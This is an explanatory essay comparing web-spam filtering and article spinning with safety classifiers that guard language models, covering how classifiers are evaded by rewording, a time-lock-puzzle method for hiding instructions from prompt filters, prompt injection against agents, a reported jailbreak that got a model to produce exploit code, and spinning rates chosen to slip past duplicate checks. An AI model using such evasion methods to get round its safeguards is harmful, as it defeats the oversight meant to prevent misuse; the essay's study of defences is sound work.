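# What web spam and article spinning teach about safety classifiers for language models

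## The comparison between spam filters and safety classifiers

Since the 1990s, search engines have filtered web spam, which is pages or links made mainly to raise a site's search ranking rather than to serve readers. A safety classifier is a newer kind of filter, a model that checks a language model's input, output or both to determine whether to block it. AI companies use safety classifiers to keep their models from helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. People can try to get past either kind of filter by rewording what they send and trying again, and some people who work on AI security expect safety classifiers to fare much as spam filters have.

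### How a search engine ranks pages

Google's public guide *Automatically generating and ranking results* outlines how its search engine picks a few pages from an enormous index and orders them. The system first interprets the query, so that a search for "change laptop brightness" can also find a manufacturer's page that uses the word "adjust". It then estimates each page's relevance. The most basic sign is that the page contains the same words as the query, for example in its headings. Among relevant pages, it favours those with signs of quality, such as links from other prominent sites. It also considers the searcher's location and settings, and how easy a page is to use. When pages are otherwise similar, one that loads quickly on a phone may rank higher.

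In an antitrust exhibit published by the US Department of Justice, a Google engineer named three fundamental signals: anchors, meaning links from one page to another; body, meaning the terms in the document; and clicks, which historically meant how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. A site's owner has some influence over all three. The owner writes the body and can arrange for links. Clicks are also easy to manipulate, which is one reason Google avoids simply predicting them, according to another exhibit from the department. Each signal stops being decent evidence that a page is useful once people start to manufacture it.

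They manufacture it because visitors bring sales and advertising income, and searchers mostly click the results at the top of the page. Digitad, a marketing agency, analysed 10.4 million clicks on the sites of 419 small and medium-sized businesses in Quebec between October 2024 and January 2026. The top three results took 89.2% of the clicks on the first page, and the first result took 63.6%. The gap was smaller but still large when measured per appearance, with searchers clicking the first result 36% of the time and the third 12.8%. The total number of clicks on search results may be falling. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults and found, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*, that they clicked a search result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary, against 15% where it did not.

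### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is usually a smaller model than the one it guards, and it can check that model's input, its output, or the whole exchange. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, guarded a model from the AI company Anthropic with an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and cut the answer off once the score passed a set level. The output classifier didn't see the prompt, so if the prompt set up a code, the answer might look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt.

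The classifier scores each item for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks items that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags, such as a nurse's question about a drug dose, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both.

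Anthropic did both with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were likely to be benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In biology the margin covered almost every query, and a less capable model answered instead. The company accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Two months later it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, with detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally flagged harmful content.

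### Spam fighters and machine-learning security

Both fields grew out of work on email spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defenses against them, back to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could trick a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) while the message stayed readable. Researchers did not show the same weakness in deep image-recognition networks until 2014. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that attackers got to spam detectors first because these were among the first security tools to use machine learning.

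Biggio and Roli's short history of that contest follows the pattern people now expect of jailbreaks. Spammers misspelled words that filters treated as suspicious and added words common in legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the whole message into an attached picture, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added noise to the images, and defenders trained new classifiers on visual features. Image spam declined after that, and spammers moved on to other tricks. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race because each side learns only from the other's last move, and they urge designers to simulate attacks before release. AI companies now do this by paying outsiders to try to break their classifiers.

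Spam filtering and AI security share people as well as problems. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that Sven Cattell founded in 2018, traces the first wave of AI security engineers to the spam teams at companies such as Google, Facebook and Sophos. Its *AI Cyber League* gives the example of Pedram Keyani, a founding member of Facebook's site integrity team in 2007 who now works at OpenAI. Keyani recalls how the team approached new attacks: "We measured ourselves on the speed we could detect and respond". The league is a competition in which teams defend a chatbot and attack each other's defences, and its organisers liken the attackers' probing to search engine optimisation and spam.

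Most of this history involves email and social networks. Search spammers are in a slightly different position from email spammers because they can look up a page's rank, while email spammers don't automatically learn whether their messages arrived. People who try to trick a chatbot also get feedback, in the form of a reply within seconds.

### The argument in four premises

What spam fighters went through can be put as an argument about any filter that judges text.

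1. An attacker can change the wording and keep the purpose. The spammer's misspelled and padded message still delivered its advertisement. With a language model, the attacker asks for the same forbidden help in other terms.

2. An attacker learns from rejections. Gautham Koorma's history of email spam, which 150sec republished, has a neat case. At a conference in 2004 the creator of the POPFile spam filter showed that blind attempts at evasion succeeded 0.04% of the time. Spammers then put an invisible image in each message, which signalled back when the recipient opened it. With that feedback, fewer than thirty added words could get a message through, where blind attempts had often needed hundreds. Email programs eventually blocked automatic image loading to cut the signal.

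3. Evasion is cheap compared with what it earns. Biggio and Roli point to tools that generate new variants of an attack automatically, even for unskilled users, and to an underground economy that quickly turns a successful attack into money. A jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block, has a much less obvious price.

4. The defender cannot simply tighten the filter, because false alarms are costly. Nearly everyone who writes to a chatbot has a legitimate request, and AI Village observes that these customers get mad when a filter blocks them. Fortune (2026) reported an apology from Anthropic over how it had handled some of Fable 5's safeguards, along with a warning that users might get more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

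Attackers will repeatedly beat a classifier that uses only the text. They can reword a text in practically endless ways and use feedback to find versions that get through, and they keep trying because it is profitable. The defender can't block everything similar because that would cause too many false alarms.

This conclusion is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't establish how often attackers beat a filter, which might be every week or once in two years, or how much text gets through when they do. Nor does it rule out a successful defence that considers who is sending the text as well as the text itself. A premise that held for spam may also fail for language models. Premise 1 is probably the most likely to fail, because early spam filters counted words, whereas a safety classifier is itself a language model and might recognise the same purpose in new wording.

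### Three views of what follows

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) takes the most pessimistic view, that filters eventually fail: "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". Its main theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts and runs significantly faster than the model behind it. (A filter as powerful as the model would make the model redundant, and somebody would then have to make the filter safe.) The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that hides a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and puts the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model computes for long enough to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, so it cannot tell this prompt from a harmless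 one. Blocking every prompt would stop the attack, but the theorem requires the filter to let innocent prompts through, which is a formal version of premise 4.

The theorem shows only that some models exist that no fast prompt filter can protect, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones, as in 2016, when attackers used a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case to steal over $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum. A second theorem covers output filters, even those that run for longer than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to judge. It might therefore apply to a subtly discriminatory business plan, but not to a request for a bomb recipe.

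Filters do better in tests with existing attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that nearly every jailbreak technique they evaluated could be detected by at least one safety filter, and they suggest that earlier work may have overestimated how well such attacks do in practice. But a product with a single filter catches only what that filter detects, and an operator who ran all the filters would also get all their false alarms.

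AI Village draws a milder lesson from the history of spam, that filters can keep abuse tolerable if they are continually maintained: "The objective is to build the fence and then maintain it." Its engineers propose tracking how long attackers take to find a reliable bypass and how long defenders take to respond. The first response can be a crude blocklist, followed by retraining. Mature teams spend most of their time on the hard part, which is noticing the bypass. OpenAI takes a similar view of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI agent will obey them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to scams on the web and calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The company trains an automated attacker to find new injections before real attackers do, retrains its browser agent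 against them, and hopes to make each further attack harder. By this standard spam filtering is a success, because email stayed usable even though spammers never stopped.

Email stayed usable because one spam message in an inbox does very little harm. The comparison fails for some uses of AI, where a single miss could do great harm. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that for models that might help novices make biological weapons, neither 99% nor "even one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. "We basically need, like, near perfection", he told Axios (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). That standard leaves little room for the way spam teams work, which is to study what got through and retrain. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) also calls it unacceptable to wait and see whether a biological threat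 event occurs before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

Heidecke asked for near perfection from the whole system, including the people who catch what automated detection misses. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as one successful attack. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need reliable answers to many questions, so they concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

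OpenAI evidently treats prompt injection as an ongoing problem to manage and biological weapons differently, so the last two views address different hazards more than they conflict. AI Village makes the same exception to its own rule: "If abuse is catastrophic then a more expensive solution is needed."

In June 2026 people had to decide what kind of hazard a jailbreak of Fable 5 posed. Three days after the model launched, the US government put export controls on it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for all users but objected to the directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks,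 and that recalling models over one narrow finding would halt essentially all new releases by the leading developers. AI Village thought a jailbreak was inevitable and wanted to know how quickly and how well Anthropic would patch it.

The patch took about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but, as expected from premise 4, flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Heidecke had called 99% insufficient for biology, but in this case Anthropic had found in tests that several weaker models already on the market could identify the same vulnerabilities.

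## Web spam and how search engines answered it

When spammers faked a signal in the content of their pages, search engines typically discounted that signal or added a check that was harder to fake.

### From stuffed keywords to stitched pages

Search engines first ranked pages by the words on them. Some early engines ranked a page that used the searcher's word ten times above a page that used it once, so site owners repeated words. They also added dozens or hundreds of unrelated popular words so that a page would match more queries. Google calls this keyword stuffing in its current spam policies, and gives the example of a block of text listing every city a page is trying to rank for. One remedy is to give each further use of a word less credit than the one before, as in BM25, a ranking formula that researchers in London developed in the 1990s. Engines also began to count links, and spammers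 responded by manufacturing them.

A page stuffed with keywords reads badly, which is a problem for spammers who want visitors to stay and buy something. Some hid the keywords by setting them in white on a white background, or at font size zero, so that the crawler (the program that fetches pages for the engine) read them and visitors didn't. Others put them in parts of the code that browsers never display, such as the keywords tag, where an author could list a page's subjects. Google announced in 2009 that it ignored that tag in ranking. It can't treat all hidden text as spam, because legitimate pages also hide text, in menus that fold open and in descriptions for blind people's screen readers. Its rule therefore depends on purpose, and forbids hiding text "solely to manipulate search engines".

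A server that uses cloaking sends the crawler a different page from the one it sends readers. In Google's example, the crawler gets a page about travel destinations and the reader gets one about discount drugs. No classifier can detect this from the crawler's copy alone, which may be an excellent travel page. The search engine has to fetch the page again while posing as an ordinary visitor and compare the two copies. But honest pages also change between visits, so a simple comparison raises false alarms. Baoning Wu and Brian Davison tried counting the words that three separate copies of a page had in common. Marc Najork patented a browser toolbar that would report what users saw. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* notes that the toolbar may also struggle with pages that change quickly.

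Scraping avoids most of these giveaways. The spammer copies articles from other sites or combines sentences from several of them. Each sentence looks natural because a person wrote it. The engine can catch the page only by finding the same sentences elsewhere, and spammers soon began replacing words with synonyms so that the copies would no longer match.

### A classifier built from weak signals

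Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, measured how much spam a filter could catch from a page's content. They drew 17,168 English pages at random from 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004. They inspected each page by hand and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam. Then they looked for features a program could measure that differed between spam and other pages.

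One of the best signs of spam was how far a page shrank under compression. A compression program stores a repeated passage as a pointer to the first copy, so a page that repeats itself shrinks more than usual. The typical page shrank to a little under half its size. About 70% of the pages that shrank to less than a quarter of their size were spam.

Another feature tests whether neighbouring words belong together. Take every run of *n* consecutive words on a page, where *n* is usually three or four. The probability *P* of a run is the number of times it occurs in the whole collection, divided by the total number of runs there. A page with *k* runs gets the score

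$$\text{IndepLH} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log P(w_{i+1}\cdots w_{i+n})$$

A high score means the page consists of rare word sequences, as text made of random words does. A very low score is also suspicious, probably because some spam is repetitive. The formula treats the runs as independent although they overlap, so it takes little computation. The researchers also tried a slower version that uses the probability of each word given the words just before it.

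No feature was good enough alone:

| Feature | Spam it can reveal | Why it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | Keyword stuffing | Longer pages are more often spam, but at almost every length most pages are legitimate |
| Words in the title | Stuffed titles | Pages with titles of 24 words or more are mostly spam, but only 1.2% of pages have such titles |
| Average word length | Run-together keywords such as "freemp3" | Half the pages averaging eight letters are spam, but most pages average four to six, and 10–20% of those are spam too |
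| Share of words inside links | Pages that exist to supply link text | Spam becomes only slightly more common as the share rises |
| Compression ratio | Repeated passages | 72% of pages with a ratio of 4.2 or more are spam, but only 1.5% of pages reach it |
| Share of text made up of very common words | Random dictionary words, with too few words like "the" | A spammer can add common words |
| Likelihood of word runs | Random words in natural proportions | Sentences copied from real pages look normal |

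Extreme values were good evidence of spam but rare, and ordinary values were common in both spam and legitimate pages. Each feature also targeted a particular trick, so it missed pages that used a different one. Compression ratio, the best feature, caught only 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (27.9%) and wrongly flagged 364 legitimate ones.

Ntoulas and colleagues then combined the features in a decision tree, which is a flow chart of tests that a program learns from labelled examples. The learning algorithm, C4.5, puts the tests that best separate spam from other pages near the top. The researchers trained the tree on nine tenths of the pages and tested it on the remaining tenth, and did this ten times. The tree caught 1,940 spam pages, almost three times as many as compression alone. It also wrongly flagged 364 legitimate pages, which happened to be the same number as compression alone had flagged.

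They improved on this with boosting, which trains several trees in turn (here ten), gives extra weight to the pages that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their votes. Recall, the share of spam caught, rose from 82.1% to 86.2%, and precision, the share of flagged pages that were spam, rose from 84.2% to 91.1%. False alarms fell to 199 of 14,804 legitimate pages.

These figures are for spam made by people who had not encountered the classifier. Ntoulas and colleagues warned that spammers could easily fool some of the features and that performance might decline, but they thought it would be relatively hard for one page to fool all of them. They were not very worried about the 14% of spam that got through. "Victory does not require perfection", they wrote, because a filter succeeds once effective spam costs more to make than genuine content.

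### Panda and the content farms

By 2010 content farms were producing pages that passed all of these tests. They paid freelancers small sums to write articles on whatever people were searching for. The articles were original and grammatical, and the sites served the same text to readers and to the crawler, but the articles weren't very useful.

In February 2011 Google released an update it named Panda, after one of its engineers. Two senior Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, told *Wired* that the company had shown sites to outside raters and asked them questions such as whether they would give the site their credit card number, or give their children medicine it prescribed. Google then built a classifier to separate the sites people trusted from those they didn't. Because the classifier judged trust rather than looking for tricks, a site could do badly without breaking any rule.

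Google said that Panda noticeably affected 11.8% of its US queries, a large change for one update. As an independent check, Google compared the results with data from a Chrome extension that let users block sites they disliked. Panda had demoted 84% of the few dozen sites they blocked most. Google later told site owners that poor content on one part of a site could lower the ranking of the whole site, so a content farm could no longer hide weak articles among a few good ones.

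Web spam keeps coming back in new forms. In *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, Taylor (2026) likens Google's November 2026 update to Panda and advises site owners to check which of their templated folders and subdomains lost visibility.

### SpamBrain and its numbers

Google has used a machine-learning system called SpamBrain to detect spam since 2018, though it didn't reveal the name until 2022. *Explaining SpamBrain* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google has never published the system's architecture, training data or thresholds. Google has said that SpamBrain can recognise spam during crawling and keep it out of the index, that it also affects ranking, and that it has been used against link spam since December 2022.

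Internal documents leaked in 2024, which Google confirmed were genuine, listed a spam score between 0 and 1 for each document and further scores for the host and the domain. A spokesperson warned against reading too much into outdated or incomplete information. SpamBrain apparently combines a score for the text, like the one a safety classifier produces, with scores for where the text came from. Pedro Dias, who used to work on Google's search quality team, said that sites the algorithms can't classify confidently go into a queue for human reviewers, who look for "low effort, high monetization intent".

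All the well-known figures on SpamBrain's success come from Google. The most famous is that it found 40 billion spam pages a day in 2020 (Google, 2021). Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report* gives 25 billion for 2019. According to Rijo, Google was still quoting 40 billion in September 2026, although the figure predates ChatGPT and may be far too low by now.

Google (2022) said that SpamBrain identified nearly six times more spam sites in 2021 than in 2020, and Google (2023) reported five times more in 2022 than in 2021. That is roughly a thirtyfold rise in two years, which could mean that SpamBrain got better, that spam multiplied, or both. Google gives no estimate of how much spam SpamBrain missed, which one would need to tell these explanations apart. It also does not say how many legitimate sites SpamBrain demotes by mistake. Ntoulas and colleagues published both numbers for their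 much simpler filter.

Google also regularly claims that more than 99% of visits from its search results are free of spam. It gave almost the same figure for 2020, 2021 and 2022, while the number of spam sites it detected rose sharply. The claim is plausible if spam means pages that break Google's rules, but the figure is too coarse to show a trend. It is also consistent with a great deal of spam, since Google handles more than five trillion searches a year and one percent of that is 50 billion.

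### A rule about purpose and scale

Language models made it cheap to produce the kind of articles that content farms had paid freelancers to write. Google's old rule prohibited spammy automatically generated content. In its report on 2022, Google said that AI could help people make useful pages, and that using it broke the rule only when the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. Google still had a rule specific to machine-generated text, even as such text was becoming hard to identify.

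In March 2024 Google replaced its policy on spammy automatically generated content with one on "scaled content abuse". A site breaks this policy if it fills many pages with content meant mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". People, AI or both can write the pages, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*. Google's examples include using generative AI to make many pages that add no value, stitching together other sites' content, and running several sites to hide how much one owner is producing.

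In principle, this means a spammer gains nothing by making machine text look human. But Google now has to judge scale and purpose, and a single page may show neither. A recipe on a site with 20,000 hasty recipes could be word for word what a keen amateur would write, so the evidence of spam has to come from the site's other pages. A safety classifier that reads only one request has a harder version of this problem, because the request may not show what the person will do with the answer.

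In April 2024, Google announced that its spring changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This is another company figure, and Google didn't publish a method that would let anyone check it.

### The updates of 2026

SpamBrain runs all the time, and Google announces a "spam update" when it ships a notable improvement. *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026) lists four by October 2026. They began on 24 March, 24 June, 18 August and 24 September, with gaps of 92, 55 and 37 days. The March update took 19.5 hours to roll out, a record, and the September one took almost two weeks. Google gave no reason for the difference. Outsiders can't tell whether the updates are coming faster because spam is growing or because retraining has become easier.

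Google's official notice, *August 2026 spam update* (2026), gives the update's dates (18 to 21 August) and scope (worldwide, all languages) but not its target. Search consultants therefore tried to infer the target from the sites that lost traffic. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays the view that Google was after mass-generated AI text. The four case studies in Gabe (2026), *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, partly fit this view. They involve scaled and AI-generated content, but also malicious activity and thin affiliates, which are sites that earn commission on sales while adding little to the seller's own description.

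This is weak evidence about what the update targeted. AI text is now so common on websites that some of the sites that lost rankings would have used it whatever the update targeted. A better test would compare those sites with similar ones that kept their rankings.

Spammers now also target the answers that Google's AI writes above the search results. To test how easy this was, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote an article ranking tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and published it on his little-visited website. He cited a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to anyone who asked, as he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Presumably hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so there was little to contradict him. An ordinary search engine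 might also have put his page first, but searchers would have seen that the claim came from his own website.

Companies do something similar when they publish lists of the best products in their field and put their own at the top. In May 2026 Google clarified that its existing spam policies also cover AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). By October, Google's AI answers cited such self-serving lists 38% less than before, and 83% of the answers that did cite one left out the company that had written it. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports these measurements by Lily Ray, a search consultant. Stopping manipulation at the source may be much harder, and Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, points to a Cornell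 Tech paper on why.

### Were searchers protected?

Search engines seem to have beaten the crude spam of the early 2000s, in that few people now land on a page of random keywords. It's less clear that they have kept out fluent pages written to make money from search traffic.

For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sent 7,392 product-review queries to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo over a year. For comparison, they also ran a plain retrieval system on a large crawl of the web. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales, but most of the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text. Review spam kept entering and leaving the results as the engines and the spammers adjusted to each other, and updates to the engines often helped only briefly.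 Google's results still improved somewhat over the year.

The title makes a broader claim than product reviews can support. Commissions make reviews one of the most profitable things to spam, so results for other queries may be better. The data also predate the surge in AI-generated text.

For a more recent picture there is He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, who measured how many websites consist mostly of text written by language models. They relied on Binoculars, a free detector that scores how likely a passage is to be machine-written. On one page it makes many mistakes, so they scored 15 pages from each site and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. For examples of human writing they used sites archived in 2014, and for machine writing they had language models rewrite the main text of such sites from a short description. With one page per site the method missed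 15.2% of the machine-written sites, and with 15 pages it missed 1.5%. It wrongly flagged only 0.12% of the human ones. (One of those hosted the Bible, which language models have seen so often in training that detectors take it for their output.)

He and Govindan applied the method to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022, just before and after the launch of ChatGPT, 2.0% were mostly machine-written. The share was 25.0% for sites that first appeared in the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for those from early 2026.

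They then put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing between February and August 2025 to check what searchers see. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

A machine-written site isn't necessarily spam. Many in the study belonged to plumbers, clinics and other small businesses that probably just wanted a website, and they don't break Google's policy if their pages help customers. Others look much more like scaled content abuse. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The study's results can't be extended to Google, which may demote such sites more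 than Bing does.

The true shares are probably higher, because the detector misses sites made with newer models. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 sites with the latest version of Wix, a commercial website builder, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every test site they generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. They suspect that this weakness explains the apparent dip after early 2025. A commercial detector from Pangram identified all 67 Wix sites, but surveying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Cost would matter even more to Google, which crawls billions of pages a day.

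## Article spinning and duplicate detection

Search engines would look for copied pages even if there were no spam. Stanford NLP's *Near-duplicates and shingling* cites estimates that as many as 40% of web pages duplicate other pages. Many of the copies are legitimate, such as a spare copy of an archive on a second server, but indexing them all takes storage and computing time, so search engines try to keep only one copy of each page.

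Links raise a site's rank, so spammers commonly promote a site by posting the same article on hundreds of others, each time with a link back. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, recommended that a crawler ignore any page that nearly duplicates one it already has, along with all the links on it. Hundreds of copies then raise the promoted site's rank little more than one copy would.

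Article spinning gets round this by using software to swap words and phrases for synonyms, turning one article into hundreds of versions, each different enough to pass for an original. The practice goes back to at least 2004, when a program called Article Bot was popular, according to Plagiarism Today's *Google Addresses Scraped and Spun Content*.

*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) shows two versions of one article that a spammer had posted on a German wiki and a Japanese wiki. Both were in English and linked to a site about cameras, which linked to adult webcams. Presumably hardly any users of those wikis read the article, but it only had to look original to a crawler. Spammers automated most of such a campaign with software that took an article from an online directory, often on a subject unrelated to the promoted site, spun it, ran the versions through a plagiarism checker, and posted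 them through proxies to hide their origin.

### Shingles and fingerprints

The engine can easily find exact copies by computing a short digest of each page and looking for digests that are equal. But a new date or advertisement changes a page's digest, so the engine also needs a measure of how much two pages overlap. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) proposed one that uses shingles, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The text "a rose is a rose is a rose" contains five four-word shingles, but only three different ones: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is".

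If $S(A)$ is the set of shingles in document $A$, the resemblance of $A$ and $B$ is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}$$

This is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of shingles the two documents share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two combined. It is 1 if they have the same shingles and 0 if they share none. Stanford NLP gives four words as a typical shingle length and 0.9 as an example threshold above which a search engine drops one of the pages.

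An engine with billions of pages can't compare every pair this way, so Broder compared small random samples. In one version of the method, the program gives every possible shingle a random number and stores the smallest number found on each page. The smallest number across two pages is equally likely to belong to any of their shingles, and the two stored numbers match exactly when that shingle is on both pages. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard coefficient. The program repeats this with, say, 200 different numberings, and the share of matches is a good estimate of the resemblance. Broder tried sampling on over 30 million pages from the AltaVista search engine, and 12.3 million fell into clusters of similar pages at a threshold of 50%.

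Manku and colleagues used a more compact fingerprint called simhash, which Moses Charikar devised. The program converts each word or phrase on a page into a string of 64 ones and zeros. At each position, it compares the total weight of the words or phrases that have a one there with the total weight of those that have a zero, and uses the digit with the larger total in the page's fingerprint. Pages with nearly the same words get nearly the same totals, so their fingerprints differ in only a few places. For a collection of 8 billion pages, they found that counting pages as near-duplicates when their fingerprints differed in at most three digits worked reasonably well.

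### One changed word in four

Broder already saw that long shingles might be too sensitive to small edits, because changing one word changes every shingle that contains it. Take this sentence and a spun version of it:

> This small camera takes clear pictures in dim light and is easy to carry.

> This small camera shoots clear pictures in poor light and is simple to carry.

Each sentence has 14 words and so 11 four-word shingles. If the spinner had changed only "takes", which is in four of the shingles, the two sentences would share seven of 15 distinct shingles, giving a Jaccard coefficient of 7/15, or 0.47. The spun version also changes the eighth and twelfth words, so any four consecutive words include a changed one and the sentences have no shingle in common. Their coefficient is 0/22, the same as for two sentences on unrelated subjects, although a reader would hardly notice the changes.

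Shorter shingles would help. If the shingles are single words, the two sentences share 11 of 17 and score 0.65. But single words ignore word order, and unrelated articles have many words in common, so there would be more false alarms. The makers of The Best Spinner, a program that Zhang and colleagues studied, advised users in their manual to change at least one word in four. They chose that rate because, they said, plagiarism checkers need shingles of four words or more to avoid too many false alarms.

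Simhash tolerates just as little change, even though it doesn't use shingles. If a spinner replaces a quarter of the words and all words have equal weight, the expected number of differing digits is $64\arccos(0.75)/\pi$, or about 15, which is far above the limit of three.

### The Best Spinner

Zhang and colleagues chose The Best Spinner because people on spammers' forums treated it as the standard tool. It looks like a word processor. The user loads an article, and the program marks the words it can replace and lists the alternatives in curly brackets, a notation that spammers call spintax:

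`This small camera {takes|shoots|captures} clear pictures in {dim|poor|low} light`

The program makes a version by picking one option from each bracket. This line has nine versions. An article with 100 brackets and two options in each has $2^{100}$ versions, or more than a million trillion trillion, though two versions chosen at random will typically agree at about half of the brackets.

The alternatives come from a dictionary that the program's makers compiled by hand. In August 2013 it held 750,114 synonyms for 92,386 words and phrases. The user chooses whether the program tries to replace every word or only one in two, three or four, and how many synonyms it may consider. Another setting removes the original word from the brackets so that it cannot appear in the spun text.

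Zhang and colleagues ran a spinning program on a 482-word article about mobile advertising, using 16 combinations of settings. When they set the program to replace one word in four, 78–84% of the words in the spun versions also occurred in the original. When they set it to replace every word, 35–69% still did, partly because the program can't replace words that aren't in its dictionary.

Spun text can read badly, but a spammer who only wants links can tolerate that. Another spinner, Spinbot, turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", one of the garbled terms collected in *Tortured phrases* (2021).

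### How DSpin finds spun articles

Zhang and colleagues built their detector, DSpin, around the words that The Best Spinner can't replace. It works in five steps:

1. Get the spinner's dictionary. The Best Spinner downloaded the latest one every time it started, and the researchers worked out how to obtain and decode a copy.

2. Divide the words of each article into those that the dictionary lists, which the spinner may replace, and those that it doesn't, which should survive every spin. Zhang and colleagues call the survivors immutables. A camera's model number would probably be one.

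3. Compare articles by their immutables alone. DSpin computes the Jaccard coefficient as before, with immutables in place of shingles, and keeps pairs that score at least 75%.

4. Check those pairs on the remaining words. DSpin counts the words that both articles contain, then the words that are synonyms of each other, then the synonyms of synonyms. It confirms the pair if at least 70% match.

5. Join the confirmed pairs into clusters, each of which should come from a single source article.

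Immutables made up only about 6% of the average article, so DSpin has much less text to compare than a shingle method. It also avoids comparing every pair of articles. Instead, DSpin lists the articles that contain each immutable, then counts how many of these lists any two articles share.

The fourth step is needed because unrelated articles can match on a few foreign words or symbols. It has to check synonyms of synonyms because the dictionary is inconsistent. If one version has "shoots" where another has "captures", the dictionary may not list either word under the other but may link both to "takes". This check is slow, so DSpin runs it only on pairs that pass the third step.

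For the controlled test, the researchers made five spun versions of the advertising article at each of the 16 settings and measured how similar they were. They used five unrelated articles as a control.

| What the method compares | Similarity of spun versions, by setting | Similarity of unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word shingles | 21–61% | 20% |
| Parts of speech in each sentence | 21–39% | 20% |
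| Words the spinner never changes | 75–98% | 28% |
| Words the spinner can change, allowing for synonyms | 77–93% | 59% |

Comparing shingles failed even at the lightest settings. When the spinner was set to replace one word in four, the spun versions scored between 41% and 61%, below the 90% at which a search engine might treat two pages as near-duplicates. Comparing parts of speech worked no better, because the spinner often replaced a word with a phrase or with a different part of speech. Comparing the words the spinner left unchanged separated the two groups clearly at every setting.

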